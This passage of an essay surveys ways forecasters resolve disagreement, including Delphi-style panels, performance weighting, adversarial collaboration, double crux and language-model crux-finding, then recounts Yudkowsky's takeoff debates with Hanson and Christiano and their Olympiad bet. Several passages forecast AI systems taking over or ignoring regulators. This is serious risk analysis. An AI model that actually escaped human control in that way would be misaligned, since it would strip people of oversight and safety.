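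The facilitator then shows everyone all the answers under code names, and the group discusses them. Members explain how they interpreted the question and what evidence they used, and look for reasons the highest and lowest answers might be right. They don't have to agree. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these estimates.

The conversation is most useful for exposing differences in definition. If one forecaster counts chip design as AI research and another doesn't, they may exchange anonymous reasons for several rounds without noticing, but a discussion can reveal the difference in a minute.

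In a test of the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) published in 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people of varying expertise to eight groups, which forecast 14 physical and biological events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled group forecasts were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved both. The test compared people's estimates before and after discussion, but it didn't compare IDEA with another procedure. It also covered events that occurred soon enough for the forecasts to be checked.

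The Sheffield framework, by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, goes further by requiring a single answer from the group. The experts first read a shared dossier of evidence and point out gaps in it. Each then privately sets limits, a median and quartiles for the uncertain quantity, and the facilitator plots these judgements as curves. After discussing why the curves differ, the group agrees on a single curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing their estimates and hearing the discussion.

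Alice can still believe that an intelligence explosion has a 50% chance, and Bob that it has a 1% chance, while both accept that an observer who found them equally credible would choose a probability in between. But the observer needs a prior too, and if Alice and Bob differ only in their priors, they will disagree again, though less sharply, about which prior the observer should have. The last step also takes place in the open, so a forceful expert can still steer it, and much depends on the facilitator. Few studies have directly tested whether the framework makes forecasts more accurate.

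### Weighting experts by their record

The methods so far usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, instead tests the experts. Alongside the questions of interest, they answer questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

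Over 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest, and one above the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 9, 7 and 2 scores about 0.57. An overconfident expert whose narrow ranges produce counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001. The analyst multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts below a chosen calibration cut-off get no weight.

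In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies. They used 80% of each study's test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Performance-weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 studies. Their advantage came from precision, since they were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated.

Rowe and Wright still favour equal weights in most forecasting, because analysts rarely have a good measure of expertise and people's confidence in themselves is a poor substitute. Expertise is especially hard to measure for takeoff, because nobody has a track record of predicting one. An analyst could test forecasters on next quarter's benchmark scores, but someone who extrapolates benchmarks well may have no special insight into what happens once AI does all the research.

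### When discussion helps and when it harms

The largest experiment on forecasting teams was the Good Judgment Project. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues entered it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams, whose members shared information and challenged each other's reasoning. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The project also identified superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in such tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years.

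Unlike takeoff forecasters, those teams worked on questions that resolved regularly, so members learned who had been right and which habits worked. Their tournament scored them only on accuracy, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also rewarded persuasion.

Discussion can help even without this feedback. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. The participants answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first estimates. Group members could correct each other's poor reasoning, and mistakes did not spread between groups because the groups never spoke to each other.

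Without such separation, people may herd, moving towards each other's answers without learning anything. In a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Switzerland estimated geographical facts and crime statistics several times. When the students could see others' estimates, their answers became less diverse but collectively no more accurate, and the students grew more confident.

Averaging forecasts reduces error less when the forecasters' errors are correlated. If *n* forecasters have errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Suppose ten forecasters are each typically off by 20 percentage points. With independent errors, their average is typically off by about 6. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all rely on the same report about Anthropic, it is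 off by about 15, and adding more forecasters with the same correlation could not bring that below 14.

Group polarisation is a different danger, in which discussion makes like-minded people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs more conservative. Opinions converged within each group, while the two cities moved further apart. A panel of only company researchers, or only academics, could likewise become more extreme about takeoff and mistake its growing agreement for progress.

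Forecasters who pool independent evidence may all be right to move further in the same direction. An organiser can tell whether such a shift is justified only by asking what new evidence each person heard. Private first estimates help because they record what people thought before anyone influenced them. Recruiting panellists from both camps makes it less likely that they hear only arguments for the view they already hold.

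### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents produce new evidence together, whereas mixing the camps leaves both sides with the evidence they already had. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method, although researchers who disagreed about goal-setting had published a similar joint experiment in 1988.

The opponents first narrow their dispute to a question they could answer with data, and appoint a neutral arbiter they both trust. They agree on a measure and a design, and each side writes down what it predicts and which results would change its mind. They register the plan publicly before collecting data, have someone without a stake in the outcome analyze it, and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. The joint paper states what they still dispute.

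Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) used this method in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* to examine an old dispute in political psychology. Some researchers hold that conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs, some that left and right are equally rigid, and others that people at the political extremes are more rigid than moderates. Each camp could cite supporting studies, partly because each could choose its own measure of rigidity.

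The team, which included members of all three camps, listed 44 such measures. Each adversary rated them independently, and the team discarded any that a member thought flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. The team then tested political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. For example, it paired the statement that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents with the statement that state economies do better under Republican governors.

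In the two main studies, a total of 6,181 participants rated the accuracy of one statement from each pair on a scale from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence, and rated the same statements again. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. Across both studies, a one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported conservatism was associated with about one point or slightly less of a reduction in movement, and the same increase in political extremism with a reduction of 1.0 to 1.5 points.

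The adversaries agreed on these numbers and doubted that such small effects mattered much in practice. Yet they expected some scholars to see the results as support for the theory that the right is more rigid, and others to see them as support for symmetry. They had deliberately not set a minimum effect size in advance, so the data could show how large the difference was but not whether it was large enough to matter. So forecasters of takeoff who agree to watch an indicator should also agree beforehand on how much each possible reading would change their probabilities.

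Even well-designed adversarial collaborations seldom convert a participant to the opposing view. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, often saying that each theory held under different conditions. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not updated enough. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research.

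These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since everyone who replied came from a project that had been published or was close to publication. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher, arguing that such projects are rare, often end by calling for more research, and fail to overcome their participants' biases. Isch and colleagues partly agree about the bias, but they count a more precise understanding of the problem as a success. The two assessments differ mainly on whether a collaboration should decide which side is right.

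Researchers cannot study takeoff with an experiment like the one on rigidity. Bowes and colleagues could measure thousands of people before and after they saw evidence, and repeat the study six months later. For takeoff, there is only one world in which AI might automate its own development, and no control. The measure of acceleration is also in dispute, since METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on how the analysts handled the benchmarks.

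Parts of the dispute are easier to test. For instance, a company could give matched research teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much the extra power helps. This would be evidence about whether the need to run experiments limits progress. The result would hold for the researchers and models of that time, but a sceptic could still doubt that it applied to far more capable AI systems.

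### Double crux

Two people who can't settle a disagreement by experiment can use double crux to look for a question whose answer would change one of their minds. The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality in California and is popular in the rationalist community, a largely online movement that tries to improve human reasoning. Duncan Sabien described it in 2017. The pair first restate their disagreement specifically enough that both know what would count as being right. Each then privately lists their cruxes, the beliefs they couldn't give up without changing their mind about the main question. They compare lists and look for a question that is a crux for both but on which they expect different answers. They then investigate that question, and if it is just as hard to resolve, they look for the cruxes behind their answers to it.

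The technique is based on the idea that people often argue about points that would not change their minds. A forecaster may spend an hour disputing a benchmark result and then admit that their estimate would be the same either way.

Sabien's version suits beliefs that people either hold or reject. With probabilities, a question can matter to both people and still not bring them closer. Suppose Alice gives an intelligence explosion a 60% chance and Bob gives it 10%. They consider two questions, and write down their estimates for each possible answer:

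| Question | | Chance of yes | Explosion if yes | Explosion if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI research advance quickly without large experiments? | Alice | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| | Bob | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Will governments halt large training runs? | Alice | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| | Bob | 20% | 2% | 12% |

The question about experiments is a convergent crux, meaning that answering it should bring Alice's and Bob's estimates closer together. Either answer would narrow the gap from 50 percentage points to 15. Learning whether governments will halt training would also change both estimates, but the gap would become 18 points if they do and 58 if they don't. Alice and Bob both put the chance of a halt at 20%, so the expected gap is still 50 points.

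If two people assign the same probability to each possible answer to a question, the average of each person's later estimates must equal their present estimate. The average difference between them therefore stays the same, so the expected size of the gap cannot shrink. They can expect a question to bring them closer only if they assign different probabilities to its answers. Alice and Bob should therefore look for intermediate steps on which their forecasts differ, even if these are not the most important uncertainties about AI.

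Published controlled tests of double crux are hard to find, so the case for it rests mostly on its logic and on users' experience. Because the two people talk directly, it has none of Delphi's protection against the influence of status or friendship. It also works poorly when a disagreement is the sum of 20 small differences, none of which would change either person's estimate much.

### Language models as aids

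Finding cruxes takes time, and opponents may not want to meet. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map disputes between people who had never debated each other. They used long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, many with AI researchers. The models broke each speaker's argument into premises and labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. They then compared optimists with pessimists and marked the premises that contradicted each other.

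On existential risk, the speakers differed mainly over causal claims and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about questions such as how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk needed months of structured work to identify similar sources of disagreement.

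Such a map can include premises that nobody stated. Across all topics, 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models had to infer. Two human coders checked the arguments of 30 speakers, but the speakers themselves couldn't correct misreadings as they could have in a live exchange. The method also can't show what would change a speaker's mind, because people's public arguments may not be the reasons they hold their views.

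Naming a useful crux in advance is harder than mapping an existing argument. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 Polymarket prediction-market questions. For each one, the models had to name another question that would resolve within a given 30-day period and shed light on the outcome. The benchmark scored each of these cruxes by how much the market price changed around the time the crux resolved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market at 50% moving to about 57% or 43%. Picking moments at random scored 0.007 bits (about 55% or 45%), and the best moment in each period, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.129 bits (about 71% or 29%).

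Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. But scores correlated closely with general ability, so stronger models may do better. Dai and colleagues could not fairly test the newest models because they might have seen the outcomes in training.

The wording of a crux made a large difference to its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market on whether any jewels would be returned, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, so the second scored 0.002 bits. A takeoff crux that resolves only when automated research is officially confirmed could be equally uninformative by then.

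*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can foresee where their own forecasts will disagree. The researchers had a model forecast each of 59 basketball games nine times from the same scouting reports. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which the two took different sides (the actual cruxes). They also asked the model to predict those questions beforehand, then grouped all the questions by meaning. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% when the researchers randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels.

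A result below chance means the predicted and actual cruxes tended to be about different things. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, while its forecasts differed on whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. On 15 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for shuffled labels, but in that test the predicting model lacked the web searches that informed the forecasts. The main tests used small models, and none involved a dispute between people. Still, they suggest that an organiser should first collect the participants' written reasoning and then have a model compare it, rather than ask the model to predict their disagreements.

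Language models have assisted in one completed adversarial collaboration. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues worked with two camps who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered studies. The camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after the data came in. The project had no comparison group without AI, and the new data may explain most of the convergence.

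A model can also draft a compromise. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the Habermas Machine, which turns people's opinions into a group statement and revises it after their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. The method may help opponents write a joint document, but a statement they all like may still be an inaccurate forecast.

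### Who changes their mind

Whether people change their estimates at all may depend on how much of the argument they have already heard. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then challenged him with counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. The two organisers surveyed the audience before and after, and matched the answers of 89 people. They asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which is a question about existential risk, not takeoff.

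The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found that the less people had previously heard about the subject, the more they tended to move:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
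| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up to the experts. Ideal reasoners would behave roughly this way, because an argument they have already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1 when they hear it again. But newcomers may also defer more to a confident speaker, and experts may have reputations to protect. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The answer bands were up to 20 points wide, which could hide smaller changes, and only two experts (20%) moved down.

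The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, though the survey couldn't show whether their new estimates were better. Forecasters who have argued about takeoff for years resemble the ten experts more than the 15 newcomers. Repeating familiar arguments is unlikely to change their minds much, so a joint review has to offer evidence they haven't seen or expose an assumption they haven't noticed.

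## Yudkowsky's written debates with Hanson and Christiano

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared a blog called Overcoming Bias, spent several weeks answering each other's posts on whether AI would produce an intelligence explosion. They were the first people to argue about takeoff at length in public, and they had no facilitator and no agreed question. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute that Soares now leads, and thought such an explosion could kill everyone. In 2021 he debated takeoff again, this time with Christiano, who shared many of his fears. That debate led to a bet, which was settled in 2025.

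### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 to 2011

Yudkowsky argued that people have always improved their tools and knowledge but not the brains that do the improving. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit, because each improvement would also make it better at finding the next one. The outcome would depend on how much further improvement each one led to. Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was a nuclear pile, in which each neutron releases some number of further neutrons. If that number averages 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about a 22,000th of its size after 10,000 generations. If it averages 1.001, the burst grows about 22,000-fold. The two piles are almost identical in design, so by analogy an AI project might look unremarkable until shortly before it overtook everyone else. Yudkowsky expected this to happen within weeks or hours, and thought a single project could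 do it alone.

Hanson started from the record of economic growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 1,000 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after they industrialized. If another transition followed the same pattern, output might come to double in weeks. Hanson thought such an acceleration was possible, but he doubted that one team could keep it to itself. In past transitions, growth came from many innovations that people sold, copied and built on. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates Hanson's view with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railroad. Hanson expected AI to need a similar accumulation of knowledge, more than any one project could produce without trading with the rest of the world.

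The two also disagreed about what could count as evidence. Hanson wanted to use concepts already tested on many past cases, such as how innovations spread, and distrusted concepts devised for one unprecedented event. Yudkowsky replied that every case in Hanson's record was the work of the same kind of human brain, so the record couldn't show what happens once the brain itself changes. He preferred to reason from causes, which he thought could support rough claims about what would happen but not precise dates. Each in effect gave the other's best evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1, so more evidence of the same kind would not have brought them to agreement.

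Yudkowsky and Hanson did identify their main disagreement, which was largely about whether general intelligence depends on a few deep insights that one team might find or on a huge stock of separate pieces of knowledge. Neither persuaded the other, and in 2011 they debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street. By Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and Hanson attached little importance to the change. Jane Street planned a new panel on the same subject for October 2026, according to a sponsor's message in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*.

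Ten years later, Yudkowsky thought that AI progress from 2015 to 2020 had supported his side of the argument even more than he had predicted, and he counted this as his own error. He was referring to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, its protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He added that none of them seemed to have surprised Hanson. The 2008 posts were mostly about mechanisms and contained few dated forecasts, so readers have no neutral way to decide how much these systems should count as evidence.

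### Small accelerations before large ones

Christiano accepted far more of Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson had. He and Yudkowsky both expected AI to end up well beyond human ability and feared that people would lose control of it, but they disagreed about what the world would look like just beforehand. Their text conversations began in September 2021, when Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds passage by passage. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on AI timelines, joined later sessions.

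The essay predicted a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, meaning that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in one year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubled in two. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built and used a merely very powerful one. Years before there was an AI that could take off in a day, there would be one that could take off in a month, so the takeoff would start with the earlier AI.

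He applied this to AI research. At some point, people and AI systems together will make progress twice as fast as people would alone. If the pace then doubles in 12 months, again in six, again in three, and so on without limit, all the doublings fit within two years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore also ends explosively, and is slow only in that the world sees a year or more of acceleration first.

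Christiano's argument also depended on investment. He expected companies to be spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on AI by then, and argued that cheap, enormous improvements are rare in a field where so many people are looking for them. He thought AlphaGo had advanced so quickly because a large laboratory took up a problem that had previously attracted very little investment.

History gives this some support. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test, even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. Output estimates are least reliable for the period of the two exceptions, but both fall around the rise of farming and the first cities, which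 weakens this support for anyone who thinks of AI as a change on that scale.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human species. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but nothing close to a tenth of humans' impact on the world. A small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain made it general enough for nuclear physics, which our ancestors had never needed. He concluded that a design with 95% of the parts of a world-changing AI might have almost none of its effects. He also cited Bitcoin, which had no forerunner that used most of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not just planes that flew 80% slower.

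Christiano answered that companies will try to make every generation of AI useful, which evolution did not do with chimpanzees, so they should find the intermediate steps that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might develop differently, not that it would develop smoothly. He also doubted that the intermediate systems would noticeably raise economic output even if they existed. He argued that a better vaccine design does little while regulators take a year to approve it, and better building robots do little where building houses is illegal. He thought it most likely that the world economy would keep growing at an ordinary rate until an AI capable of ignoring regulators ended it.

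This last point exposed a misunderstanding. Christiano had assumed that Yudkowsky expected hugely profitable AI products to appear out of nowhere. By the end of the first session, Christiano said his main update was learning that Yudkowsky didn't expect this, because he thought regulation and general sluggishness would hold the profits back. Learning this did not change Christiano's own forecast.

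### The same Go games, two readings

One factual estimate did change. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a break in the trend, but Christiano thought he was exaggerating the jump and went through the numbers. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 until 2015. By that measure, the first AlphaGo was not far ahead of schedule when it reached professional level, but Christiano initially estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, was about five years ahead of the trend.

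He then redid the calculation using Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more because self-play inflates ratings. His best guess was about ten years, which he agreed was much bigger than five.

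Yudkowsky had objected that someone can always find a measure, after the event, that makes a jump look smooth. Christiano pointed out that the Go graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Correcting a factor-of-two error about AlphaZero had no visible effect on their larger disagreement over whether AI would resemble Go. Christiano still regarded Go as a neglected problem that a rich laboratory had suddenly taken seriously, and expected no such neglect in AI research itself. Yudkowsky thought that important inventions usually come from neglected corners of big fields, as the atomic pile did.

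### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about AI, science or technology. He was tired of hearing that events kept surprising people who shared his views, and said that Yudkowsky should either name predictions in advance or stop claiming a track record. Yudkowsky didn't accept that this was solely his responsibility. He suggested that Christiano describe how he expected the next five years to go, so that Yudkowsky could object to whatever looked wrong.

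Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed many candidate predictions. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would roughly double each year rather than grow tenfold. Yudkowsky said his model allowed for large jumps in its use, but he had no firm view on whether anyone could charge much for it. Christiano predicted that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would be modest at first and then climb steadily, while Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years. Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, and Yudkowsky had no counter-prediction.

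Economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, driven by automation. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the world was too close to ending for four such years to happen first, so he would have little time to benefit from winning. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect either before the world had faced the main danger from AI.

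Yudkowsky thought that he expected business as usual until the world began to end sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth that ended the world smoothly. Until then, both would extrapolate the same straight-line trends. If so, almost nothing that happened in the next few years could be strong evidence for one view over the other. Christiano suspected that their near-term forecasts did differ and that they hadn't yet found where. But he granted that the real disagreement might have no early consequences, and said that in that case neither of them should claim credit for how ordinary events turned out. This seems right, and it applies equally to both views, because a theory about what happens above some threshold can be true without predicting anything below it, but events below the threshold then can't support the theory.

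### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a question on which their forecasts differed. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems over two days. They estimated the probability that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under contest time limits. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, said 8%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms and treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, with a rule for deciding which problem that was.

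They scored the bet in bits, with no money at stake. A forecaster's score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probability he gave the actual outcome to the probability his opponent gave it.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano |

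Because both men thought a gold unlikely, a gold would be stronger evidence for Yudkowsky than its absence would be for Christiano. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally would shift to odds of 2 to 1 (about 67%) for Yudkowsky after a gold, but only to about 52% for Christiano after four years without one.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems within the time limits. That gave both 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. (Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had also given probabilities for an AI gold.)

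There was some doubt about whether the result counted. They had based the question on a challenge that required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, and neither company had done so. But Yudkowsky had noticed this rule in 2021, called it a foolish obstacle, and said his 16% was the probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. When OpenAI's announcement appeared, one reader of the original post thought it fell just short of the bet's standards, and another thought it qualified. A prediction market on the question jumped to 93%, then resolved yes after Christiano confirmed the outcome.

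Neither model solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his more specific doubt held up in 2025. That doubt had looked weaker a year earlier, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the sixth problem of the 2024 contest, though it took far longer than contestants get. But under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was the third, which AlphaProof did not solve. The third problem was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, and he expected machines to find combinatorics harder.

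### What one bit is worth

Yudkowsky won, but the bet was never likely to be very informative. If his 16% was right, his average gain would have been 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, Christiano's average gain would have been 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. They would typically have needed 20 or more independent bets of this kind to accumulate the one bit that Yudkowsky happened to win. Christiano wanted a larger portfolio of bets for this reason, but they had only this one.

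Even a full bit overstates how much the bet's outcome should change an observer's view of the two men. Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, observers should double the weight they gave his opinions relative to Christiano's. A reader objected that a factor of 1.05 would be more accurate, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, when people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

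Yudkowsky won, but his 16% was still not a good forecast, and both he and Christiano underestimated AI on this question. Another reader of the post had said 30%, which scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's forecast and 1.9 bits better than Christiano's. The prediction market stood at 58% early on, until a trader who thought that was far too high pushed it down to 40%.

Christiano wrote down beforehand how much the result would change his view of takeoff. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on steady scaling. It might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, a timeline forecast, from 25% to 40%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 2. Since his 30% had to equal the probability-weighted average of his later estimates,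 an 8% chance that a gold medal would raise it to 50% implies a 92% chance that the lack of one would lower it to about 28%.

He added that if an AI won gold in some of the years but not all, and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would shift his estimate in the same direction, but by less. That is what happened, so by his own standard his estimate after July 2025 should have been between 30% and 50%, before counting anything else he had learned since.

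The bet also tested little of what the two had argued about. Christiano said it would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving, or about trend extrapolation, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. It also had little bearing on investment in economically important areas. He and Yudkowsky even favoured similar methods for proving theorems. Readers noted that a gold medal was a noisy measure as well. A contestant can sometimes win one by solving four problems out of six, and a program that solves geometry problems by brute-force algebra may get lucky in a year with the right mix of problems. By the time the result came in, one reader who had followed the discussion said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

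### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now expects very powerful AI much sooner than he used to. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He also put the risk of AI taking over in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

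His one-in-three chance of superintelligence by late 2027 is a conditional timeline forecast, so it isn't directly comparable to his old 25% for transformative AI by 2040 or his 30% for a hard takeoff. But it clearly shows that he has shortened his timelines a great deal.

Christiano attributes his alarm to recent events, which had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks". In the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, his main short-term worry is that companies are increasingly automating AI development itself. Mowshowitz elsewhere presents Christiano's new estimate as a reaction to METR's report on Anthropic. The timing fits, since METR published the report earlier that month, but the attribution is Mowshowitz's, not Christiano's. Cotra's thinking has been similar. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating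 AI research right now*, she reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

None of this means that Christiano has adopted Yudkowsky's theory. In 2021 Christiano insisted that AI would gradually take over AI research before anything more drastic happened, while Yudkowsky doubted that "AI doing all of the AI R&D" described anything that would happen before the end of the world. Mowshowitz thinks the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing.

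But the timing could conflict with Christiano's other prediction, that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. The world economy is growing at roughly 3% a year, far below the 19% needed to double in four years. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and output soon afterwards doubles within a year, there will have been no four-year doubling first, and takeoff will have been fast by Christiano's own definition. An observer could then say that each man's 2021 position was only partly right, Christiano's about the acceleration inside the laboratories and Yudkowsky's about how little of it would show in the economy.

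Yudkowsky tried a different approach in August 2026, when he debated the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. They began by ranking their disagreements by size. This should keep debaters from spending time on minor points, but the largest disagreement may also be the hardest to test. That was the case in 2021, when the most important disagreement was whether there is a sudden threshold for general intelligence, and it produced no bets. He and Irving debated alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Progress on it could change the probability of catastrophe given a takeoff without changing the probability of the takeoff itself.

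## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A much larger group argued about catastrophe, this time with numerical forecasts, teams and cash prizes. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, whose specialities included AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate. In their recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction. Most of the AI forecasts concerned risk and timelines rather than takeoff, although one question about economic growth was closely related to it.

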